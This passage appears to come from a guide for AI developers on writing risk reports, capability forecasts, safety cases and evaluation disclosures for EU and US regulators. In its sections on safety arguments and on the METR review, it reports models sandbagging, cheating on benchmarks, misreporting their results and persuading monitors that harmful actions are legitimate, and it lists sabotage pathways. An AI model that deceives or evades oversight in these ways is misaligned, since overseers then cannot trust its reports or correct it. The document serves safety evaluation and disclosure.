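| 3.6 months | 86 hours | 37 to 197 hours | 5.6 months |
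| 4 months | 76 hours | 33 to 176 hours | 6.3 months |
| 6 months | 54 hours | 23 to 124 hours | 9.4 months |

The slower cases are close to past rates in METR's data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025 and 185 days (6.1 months) in 2024. In a January revision, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole record.

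The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* tested how much errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put the 86-hour forecast between about 77 and 97 hours. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A developer that argues only about the growth rate will therefore miss the larger uncertainty. This error matters less if the developer defines its tier with the same tasks and human times, because the tier's threshold and the forecast would then shift together.

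Growth could also be faster than in any row of the table. Cotra reasons that AI must already be speeding up researchers' work by much more than it speeds up overall progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall rate through algorithms alone requires finding improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive to achieve that doubling. The productivity boost could grow with each new model, although new ideas become harder to find. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, the horizon would reach about 153 hours in six months.

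A long horizon may also overstate what a model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google (Google's comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon). At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in real work and 41 times what Google's managed. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to other work. The horizon still has some use, but a developer should forecast its own internal measure alongside it.

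The time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a horizon of 86 hours at 50% success becomes about 17 hours at 80%. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two and 30 minutes but climbs steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Older doubling times that include the easier range are a weak guide to growth from 27 hours.

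A developer whose best model has a 27-hour horizon could put all this in one paragraph (the probability is only an illustration):

> We think there is a 60% chance that our best model will have a 50% time horizon of 54 to 86 hours in May 2027, up from 27 hours in November 2026. If the result falls outside this range, it is more likely to be above it than below. We assume a doubling time of 3.6 to 6 months, the same set of tasks and no interruption to our computing supply. The range does not account for errors in the human completion times, which could more than halve or double every figure. We will revise this forecast if any model exceeds 50 hours before mid-February.

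The last sentence gives the AI Office something to check. At the fastest assumed rate, the horizon would reach only about 48 hours after three months, so a higher result by then would mean the assumptions had already failed.

### Limitations a reader can use

A useful statement of a limitation includes when the problem occurs, what goes wrong, how often it happens, and its consequences. Published statements often leave out the frequency. In its September card, Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's classifiers, the filters that screen requests, "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses". It says they produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. These comparisons don't include a rate, so a customer can't tell whether to expect one interruption a day or one a month.

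Anthropic had been more specific in June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, that a weaker model would then answer, and that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This is much better, but the figure includes justified interventions, and an average over all users hides what happens to the people most affected, such as a security engineer who may be interrupted every day while a novelist never is.

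The table compares a vague warning with a more useful one for an imaginary model, with invented numbers.

| Part | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "In some cases" | When a user asks the model to debug network code |
| Failure | "the model may be less helpful" | the cyber filter mistakes the request for an attack and passes it to a weaker model |
| Frequency | – | in 2% of such requests (40 of 2,000 in an October sample) |
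| Consequence | "Users should exercise caution." | The weaker model fixes half as many bugs, so users should check which model answered before relying on a fix. |

The same form works for gaps in ability. "The model has limited research judgment" is too vague to be informative, since it is true of almost any model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A developer that found the same could write that its model produced no useful evaluations in a stated number of attempts, and that nobody should rely on it to design safety tests without an expert's review.

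Publishing the exact condition under which a safeguard fails may show an attacker how to get past it. The developer can instead publish the frequency and consequence of the failure, and give the condition to the AI Office in the Model Report. If the developer has not measured the frequency, it should say so and report how many cases it has seen, since "three cases, rate unknown" is more informative than "occasionally".

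## Writing the risk assessment and the case for going ahead

Once a developer has described its model, it has to work out what serious harm the model could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether to go ahead. The Code of Practice allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. California and New York require a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it said it would, but they don't require it to find the risks acceptable before going ahead.

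### From a list of risks to a decision

The assessment starts with a list. The Code names four risks that every signatory must include:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes these easier to build or use, or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
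- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other large-scale risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

Next, the developer writes scenarios for each risk, describing who acts, what they use the model for, what obstacles they face and who is harmed. Nobody can estimate the probability of something as broad as "cyber risk", but a scenario with these details can be broken into steps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described eight pathways by which its own models could commit sabotage. They include doing deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of successor models and sabotaging decisions within a major government.

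The developer then estimates probability and severity. Under the Code, it can use a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or percentage probabilities paired with sums of money. Numbers take more work and can look more precise than they are, but they let a reader see which assumption matters most.

The developer then compares the estimate and the test results with the risk tiers in the framework. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Including an unreached tier requires the developer to state in advance which capabilities would concern it next.

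Before deciding whether to go ahead, the developer adds a safety margin. Under the Code, the margin must allow for three kinds of error: the model may improve after the assessment, the assessment may have understated the risk, and the safeguards may fail. Tests often understate a model's abilities because too little technical work went into drawing out the most it can do, a problem known as weak elicitation.

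### A worked example: ransomware

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. All the figures below are invented.

In the scenario, a criminal group has ordinary hacking skills but nobody who can write new exploits. The group uses the model to break into a remote-management tool, the software that IT firms use to look after their clients' computers. It then uses that tool to lock the files of several hundred organisations at once, including hospitals, and demands payment. The developer estimates how often this would happen in the year after release.

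| Step | Source of the estimate | Best estimate | With safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try | Banned accounts, threat intelligence | 20 | 20 |
| Share that get past the account checks and filters | Attacks by a test team | 10% | 25% |
| Added chance that the model gives a group a working way in | Tests against models already on the market | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the attack spreads before anyone fixes the flaw | Past attacks | 20% | 20% |
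| Expected attacks in the year | The four figures multiplied | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The third row counts only what the new model adds, since some groups would succeed with existing tools. The margin raises the second figure because someone may find a new way around the filters. It raises the third because the tests may have missed some ability and because the model will get better tools after release. Together these changes make the estimated risk five times higher.

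The developer assumes, based on past attacks, that 70% of successful attacks would cause less than $100 million in damage, 25% would cause between $100 million and $1 billion, and 5% would cause more than $1 billion. Its framework limits the annual probability of an attack in each range.

| Damage from one attack | Limit | Best estimate | With margin | With margin and identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
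| Under $100 million | 10% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.16% |

On the best estimate, the developer could release the model as planned, but with the margin included, the two more serious kinds of attack exceed their limits. The developer therefore restricts exploit writing to customers whose identity it has checked. In the cautious case, it expects this to cut the share of groups that get through from 25% to 8%. All three figures then fall below their limits, so the developer goes ahead with the release.

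The developer also checks the model against the framework's tiers, and finds that it has reached the tier for helping non-experts write exploits. The next tier is for models that can break into well-defended networks without human help, which the framework defines as succeeding on at least 50% of a set of simulated networks. This model succeeds on 28%. Better elicitation added up to 10 percentage points in earlier tests, and the developer expects improvements before its next assessment to add another 5. It therefore treats 35% as the threshold, which is only 7 points above the model's current score.

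The developer should admit that the calculation has some weaknesses. It treats the 20 groups as independent, although one published trick for getting past the filters would help all of them in the same week. The 5% share for the worst attacks is based on very few past events. The limits are also a value judgement. A 0.2% annual chance means an average of one attack every 500 years, but if ten models carried the same risk, the average would be one every 50 years.

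The same table can serve more than one regulator, because $1 billion is also the damage threshold in SB 53. But SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a gang directs every step would probably fall outside the definition. The developer should note this next to the entry, so that nobody thinks it was left out of the California filing by mistake.

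### Explaining the decision

Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, the Model Report must contain the justification for going ahead, with its safety margins and the conditions under which it would fail. The developer must also describe how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators contributed. For the ransomware risk, the entry might read:

> We consider this risk acceptable because we put the annual chance of an attack costing over $1 billion at 0.16%, including our safety margin, which is below the limit of 0.2%. This depends on identity checks, without which the figure would be 0.5%. We will reopen the decision if any version of the model succeeds on 35% of the simulated networks, if anyone defeats the cyber filter for more than seven days, or if more than 25 groups attempt such attacks in a year. The head of safety recommended release on 3 March and the chief executive approved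 it on 5 March. An outside team tested the filters but not the identity checks. One member of the safety team objected that nobody had tested the 8% figure.

The conditions are useful because the developer can observe each of them. A condition such as "if the threat landscape changes significantly" would not commit the developer to anything. The limit of 25 groups comes from the table, where the chance of the worst attacks reaches exactly 0.2% at that number.

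Listing a model's limitations isn't enough to meet Measure 7.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. These warnings are sensible, but a developer would also have to say what observation would show that each one had come true.

The record of who decided should include the objection, since an auditor will want to know what the decision-makers had heard. It should also include what part AI played. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. If a model helps to judge its own safety, readers need to know how much weight its assessment carried.

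### Three arguments for safety

The ransomware case depends heavily on safeguards. Without the filters and account checks, the best estimate of the chance of the worst attacks would be 1% a year, five times the limit. A developer could instead argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, or that it can be trusted not to.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats these as means, opportunity and motive. It asks developers to write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case should include evidence on all three factors, so that it still holds if one argument fails.

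To argue that the model is not capable enough, a developer needs results from hard tests of the relevant skills, comparisons with public models, and measures of what the model achieves in the company's real work. For covert harm, the developer also needs to know whether the model can recognise a test, hide information in ordinary-looking text or reason in ways people cannot read. It must rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The capability argument is often the easiest of the three to make, and it can save work. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model's abilities were limited. But they also consider this argument the most likely to weaken with time, because models keep improving.

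An argument from safeguards needs evidence about the whole system around the model: what the model can access, how much of its code goes into use without human review, what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch, and how often they raise false alarms. The best evidence comes from people or models that try to defeat the safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of those systems could easily have missed them. Arguing from safeguards becomes harder once a model is better at security than the people who built the safeguards.

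Trust is the hardest to establish. Developers can put a model in situations where it appears able to misbehave unmonitored, look inside it for signs of deception, and record every suspicious incident in normal use. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for recording such incidents, and want reports to explain why serious misbehaviour at other companies would not happen at the developer's own. However, a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

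METR (2026) ran into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when it decides whether to release a model.

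The three arguments are also less independent than they look, because a model that was very good at deception could hide its abilities, fool the monitors and fake good intentions. A developer that relies on all three should therefore say which evidence could still be trusted if the model were deceptive. Simulated attacks by people would be more trustworthy evidence than the model's own answers to questions about its values.

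### Risk from internal use

Companies use their best models before anyone else does. Delaney and colleagues recount that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal versions may lack the usual refusals and may have access to training systems, safety tests and their own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The risk assessment therefore has to be ready before internal use begins.

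SB 53 barely specifies what the quarterly summary to California's Office of Emergency Services should contain, so either a two-page letter or a long safety case might satisfy it. The framework must cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight, but Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York set no minimum standard for the developer's plan.

People are already arguing about that gap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of having no binding provisions on internal deployment in its compliance framework. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when models change every few weeks, but it leaves the state with little to check a quarterly summary against.

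Two proposals from 2026 try to fill the gap. Both groups designed their reports to work for California, New York and the EU.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Systems riskier than any the developer has released | Any model that does sensitive work inside the company, released or not |
| Form | A safety case, with evidence on means, motive and opportunity | Answers to questions on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance |
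| Rogue employees | A full set of evidence, in a confidential annex | Mainly a question about who has access |
| Timing | Within 14 days if the old safety case no longer holds, and at least quarterly | After any significant change, and at least every 90 days |
| Public version | A summary, mostly of the risk from the models themselves | A high-level report, with details for regulators and trusted evaluators |

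The two proposals call for mostly the same evidence: what the models do inside the company, how much human review their work gets, how they compare with public models and whether anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also adopt the other group's idea that larger changes should get longer reports, so a quarter with little change needs only a short update.

They differ over what the report has to prove. Delaney and colleagues want the developer to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. Charnock and colleagues worry that disclosures could encourage similar reasoning, with companies excusing weak internal rules by pointing to competitors with weaker ones. Each riskier public release also raises the baseline for the next internal model, so a company could pass the comparison every time while risk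 grows in small steps. A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing the model with a fixed limit, like those in the ransomware table.

Charnock and colleagues have the better rule on coverage. A developer that reported only on unreleased or modified systems could miss that a public model that can edit training code is more dangerous inside the company than in a customer's browser. Delaney and colleagues are more thorough on rogue employees. They ask how many people can reach the weights, how many can use versions without safety filters, and how the company vets staff and handles security violations. They keep this information confidential because the answers would help a malicious employee.

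For a developer that won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues choose four as the priority:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

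The fourth question is especially useful because the answer is a number that regulators can follow from quarter to quarter.

Charnock and colleagues also set out the objections they expect from developers. Disclosing the share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a company's strategy or the start of a big training run, and might push rivals to go faster. Descriptions of internal work could give away valuable methods. Details of monitoring could help attackers, or a misaligned model that reads them. Some answers would be embarrassing, and staff might avoid looking for problems that they would then have to disclose. Charnock and colleagues propose short delays, rounded figures and confidential versions for regulators. These measures deal with most of the commercial objections, but the paper acknowledges that they don't help a company whose real worry is what the regulator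 will think.

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows what one developer objects to sharing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the exclusions, even for evaluators with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's reasons for excluding architecture details are that evaluators also work with other companies, that leaking them would be damaging, and that they rarely matter to a risk assessment. None of the four priority questions requires any of this material.

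### Anthropic's August 2026 report and METR's review

Anthropic has published assessments of this kind since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" by August 2026, and the new report is 186 pages long.

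In the misalignment section, Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims, using all three kinds of argument. Claim 1 is a capability argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 2 to 4 concern trust. Anthropic argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that expected harm from severe misalignment limited to certain contexts is also low. Claims 5 and 6 are that safeguards would probably limit the damage even if the models were misaligned. Claims 7 and 8 are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that the risk from someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

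This structure is a good model for other developers because a reviewer can challenge each claim separately. But developers need to state what probabilities they mean by phrases such as "very unlikely". Suppose hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop the harm. The remaining risk is 2% if those phrases mean 5% and 60%, but 0.25% if they mean 1% and 75%.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They began it before Anthropic offered METR deeper access.

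The reviewers agreed that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. 春夏冬 reports that they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They also did not think that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

That makes METR's agreement much weaker support for Anthropic's case than it first appears. METR accepted the "low" rating but doubted that most of the argument for it would work on a more dangerous model. Delaney and colleagues expect the part METR did rely on to weaken first. If Anthropic's models keep improving, the rating may not last long without better evidence on safeguards.

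Anthropic used a benchmark of covert capabilities to judge whether models could evade its internal monitoring. METR considered this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, partly because the benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some of those incidents also looked like the severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which led METR to doubt the wider argument that similar cases would be rare.

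The public version of the report also left out important evidence. The internal version included examples of past worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that the risk was higher for two of the ways a model could sabotage safety research. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

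METR mainly recommended that Anthropic have people attack the monitoring system from end to end, and that it add a missing scenario in which AI undermines the company's decisions about safety. The second recommendation is awkward for any developer that uses a model to help review its risk assessment, because the model could undermine those decisions through the review.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. It responded with feedback before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved some of their methods, but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism in the limitations section of its report, where it warned that covert capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than it believed.

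METR has similarly criticized Anthropic's case on automated research, the risk that AI greatly speeds up AI development or other research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high. A developer should therefore report the level of risk and the status of each threshold separately, so that readers who see a "low" rating don't miss a warning that should already have prompted action.

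## Reporting test results so that others can check them

The ransomware assessment relied on a model's 28% success rate against a set of simulated networks. Before trusting that figure, a reader would want to know how many networks there were, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. Measure 7.3 of the Code of Practice requires the Model Report to include every test result that matters for understanding the systemic risks, with the details needed to interpret it. California and New York require only summaries from large developers, so a system card could meet both states' requirements and still give an expert little to check.

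### What has to accompany a score

For each relevant test, the European Commission's Code requires the following:

- Method: how the developer ran the test.
- Tasks: what the model had to do.
- Scoring: what counted as success, and who or what graded the answers.
- Elicitation: what the developer did to draw out the most the model can do.
- Human baselines: how people scored on the same tasks, where that comparison makes sense.
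- Versions and settings: how scores differ between versions of the model and between test conditions.
- Samples: at least five inputs and outputs, chosen at random. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must add any transcript that materially affected its view of the risk.

Elicitation can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The Code requires the developer to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in its risk scenario could, and to test the model with tools at least as good as those customers are likely to give it.

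Safeguards can also distort a score. When outside testers ran Anthropic's Fable 5 this summer, its filters diverted some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search it to find out which model had answered. Through the API, the same filter refused these requests unless the tester had turned on the fallback. Testers had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. A risk assessor needs the pure score, although the practical one is more useful to a customer. paddo recalls that many users had concluded the model itself had got worse, until an outside tester showed that the weights were the same.

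To measure dangerous capabilities, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this for Opus 5.5 when it measured how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The result is closer to what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. But removing safeguards can reduce performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Testing both versions and reporting both scores is safer.

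The labels on results need checking too. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting listed for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark.

### Validity and reproducibility

The Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the conditions in which the developer ran it. Too few tasks, broken tools, careless grading or test answers in the training data can make the result inaccurate. Developers can support a claim of internal validity with large samples, repeated runs, graders who don't know which model they are grading, and close reading of transcripts.

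Skimming the transcripts may not be enough to check an automated grader's results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running the model on a benchmark that measures cheating. The transcripts that the grader had marked as cheating looked like false alarms at first, but closer inspection showed that the grader was right, because Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its own code used.

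A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. The Code suggests documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. In peralice's benchmark of purpose-built traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. However, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had an unintended, exploitable flaw. One task is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that a low cheating rate in the benchmark carries over to normal work.

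A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by having a third party repeat the test or by giving the AI Office what it would need to repeat it.

Published test results often lack the details others need to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the source omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

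Missing settings would matter less if several organisations routinely ran the same tests, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When more than one organisation had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The study covers only public results, so confidential Model Reports may be more complete.

### What five random samples can reveal

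Suppose a tool crashed in 5% of a test's transcripts and the grader counted each crash as a failure by the model. The score would then understate what the model can do. A reader given five randomly chosen transcripts would have only a 23% chance of seeing a crash (1 − 0.95^5). For a 95% chance, the reader would need 59 transcripts, the smallest number *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05.

| Share of transcripts with the flaw | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
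|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

These figures are based on the assumption that a reader who sees the flaw will recognise it, which is optimistic when the flaw is as subtle as the misreported numbers in peralice's transcripts.

Five sample transcripts from a test are still useful because they show what the tasks look like and whether the scoring is sensible. Pooling samples across tests also makes shared faults easier to find. If ten tests use the same faulty tool, their 50 samples together have a 92% chance of including a crash. But a developer shouldn't present five clean transcripts as evidence that a test ran properly.

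The developer can find most crashes, refusals and timeouts by searching every transcript automatically, and should report how many it found. To find flaws that software can't detect, someone has to read a larger random sample, and the report should say how large that sample was. The report should also explain how the developer chose the five samples, so that readers can tell whether they were picked at random or to make the results look good.

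### What a score from 40 tasks can show

In the ransomware example, the developer promised to reopen its decision if the model succeeded on 35% of the simulated networks. Suppose another model breaks into 12 of 40 networks. Its 30% score is below the threshold, but with so few networks it could easily have scored higher or lower by luck.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, the Wilson formula is a good choice. With *p* as the score, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

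(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the model breaks into 12 of 40 networks, the interval for its success rate is about 18% to 45%, so the test can't show that the rate is below the 35% threshold. With 40 networks, the model would have to break into eight or fewer for the whole interval to be below the threshold. If the model scored 30%, the developer would need about 350 networks to get the whole interval below 35%.

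Running the same 40 networks ten times would reduce the effect of luck on each network, but those 40 might still be easier or harder than the networks an attacker would face. A developer that can't build more tasks should compare the upper end of the interval with its threshold and look for other evidence.

An entry for this test might read as follows, again with invented details:

> The model broke into 12 of 40 simulated company networks (30%, 95% interval 18% to 45%). We tested the version of 2 October with its cyber filters off. It had a command line, a network scanner and three attempts of up to eight hours at each network, and we counted a success if any attempt worked. A script checked whether the model had read a planted file. Five professional security testers, with the same tools and time, averaged 55%. We searched all 120 transcripts for crashes and refusals, found three affected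 attempts and reran them. One of us also read 60 transcripts chosen at random and found no other faults. No human defenders were present, so the score may overstate success against a well-monitored company. Because the interval extends above our 35% threshold, this test does not show that the model is below it.

### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

Developers can use an existing format for such entries. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria in six groups and a three-page template. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts.

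| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns, which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits |
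| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

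STREAM goes further than Measure 7.3 on how results are interpreted. For full credit, a developer must say which scores would indicate that an ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before or after running the test. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can always set it so that the model passes.

The standard measures only how well developers report their tests. A developer could get a perfect score by fully describing a badly designed test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

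*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were met by none. Documentation for individual tests met a much smaller share of the criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only eight of 22 for another. For the best-documented test in each of the other reports, the count was 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and five of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

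Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden real progress in a dangerous field.

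Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a specific statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan. Developers can reasonably withhold most of such a test for security, but they could still publish one question with the pathogen's name removed.

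These findings rest partly on the judgement of three people, two of whom helped lead STREAM's development. They are also from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they don't show how current reports would do. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and their method would be easy to repeat on the 2026 cards.

### External evaluators

The Code requires external testing for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own testing, with two exceptions. A model is exempt if it meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model. A developer is also exempt if it searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then explain this in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

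The Code's definition requires an external evaluator to be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management, and free to reach its own conclusions. The definition doesn't specify whether a fee for the test counts as financial dependence, so the report should disclose any payment. The report must also explain why the developer chose that evaluator.

External evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the internal team:

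- the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chains of thought and internal data
- the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- enough computing power for long runs and reruns
- engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score
- enough time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

The 20 days are guidance rather than a fixed minimum, but a developer that allows less should explain why. According to Delaney and colleagues, METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks (about 15 business days) before the model's release in 2025.

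The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, because it could otherwise train the next model on the test. After release, it must continue to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

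Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include the external evaluators' own reports, as far as confidentiality allows. A developer's one-line summary is a poor substitute because readers can't tell from it how thoroughly the evaluator tested. For example, in the summary of its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote only that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The November card gives readers more to judge because it has a section on METR's report about Mythos 5.2's capabilities, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

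The access statement should be just as specific about what evaluators did not see. For an imaginary case:

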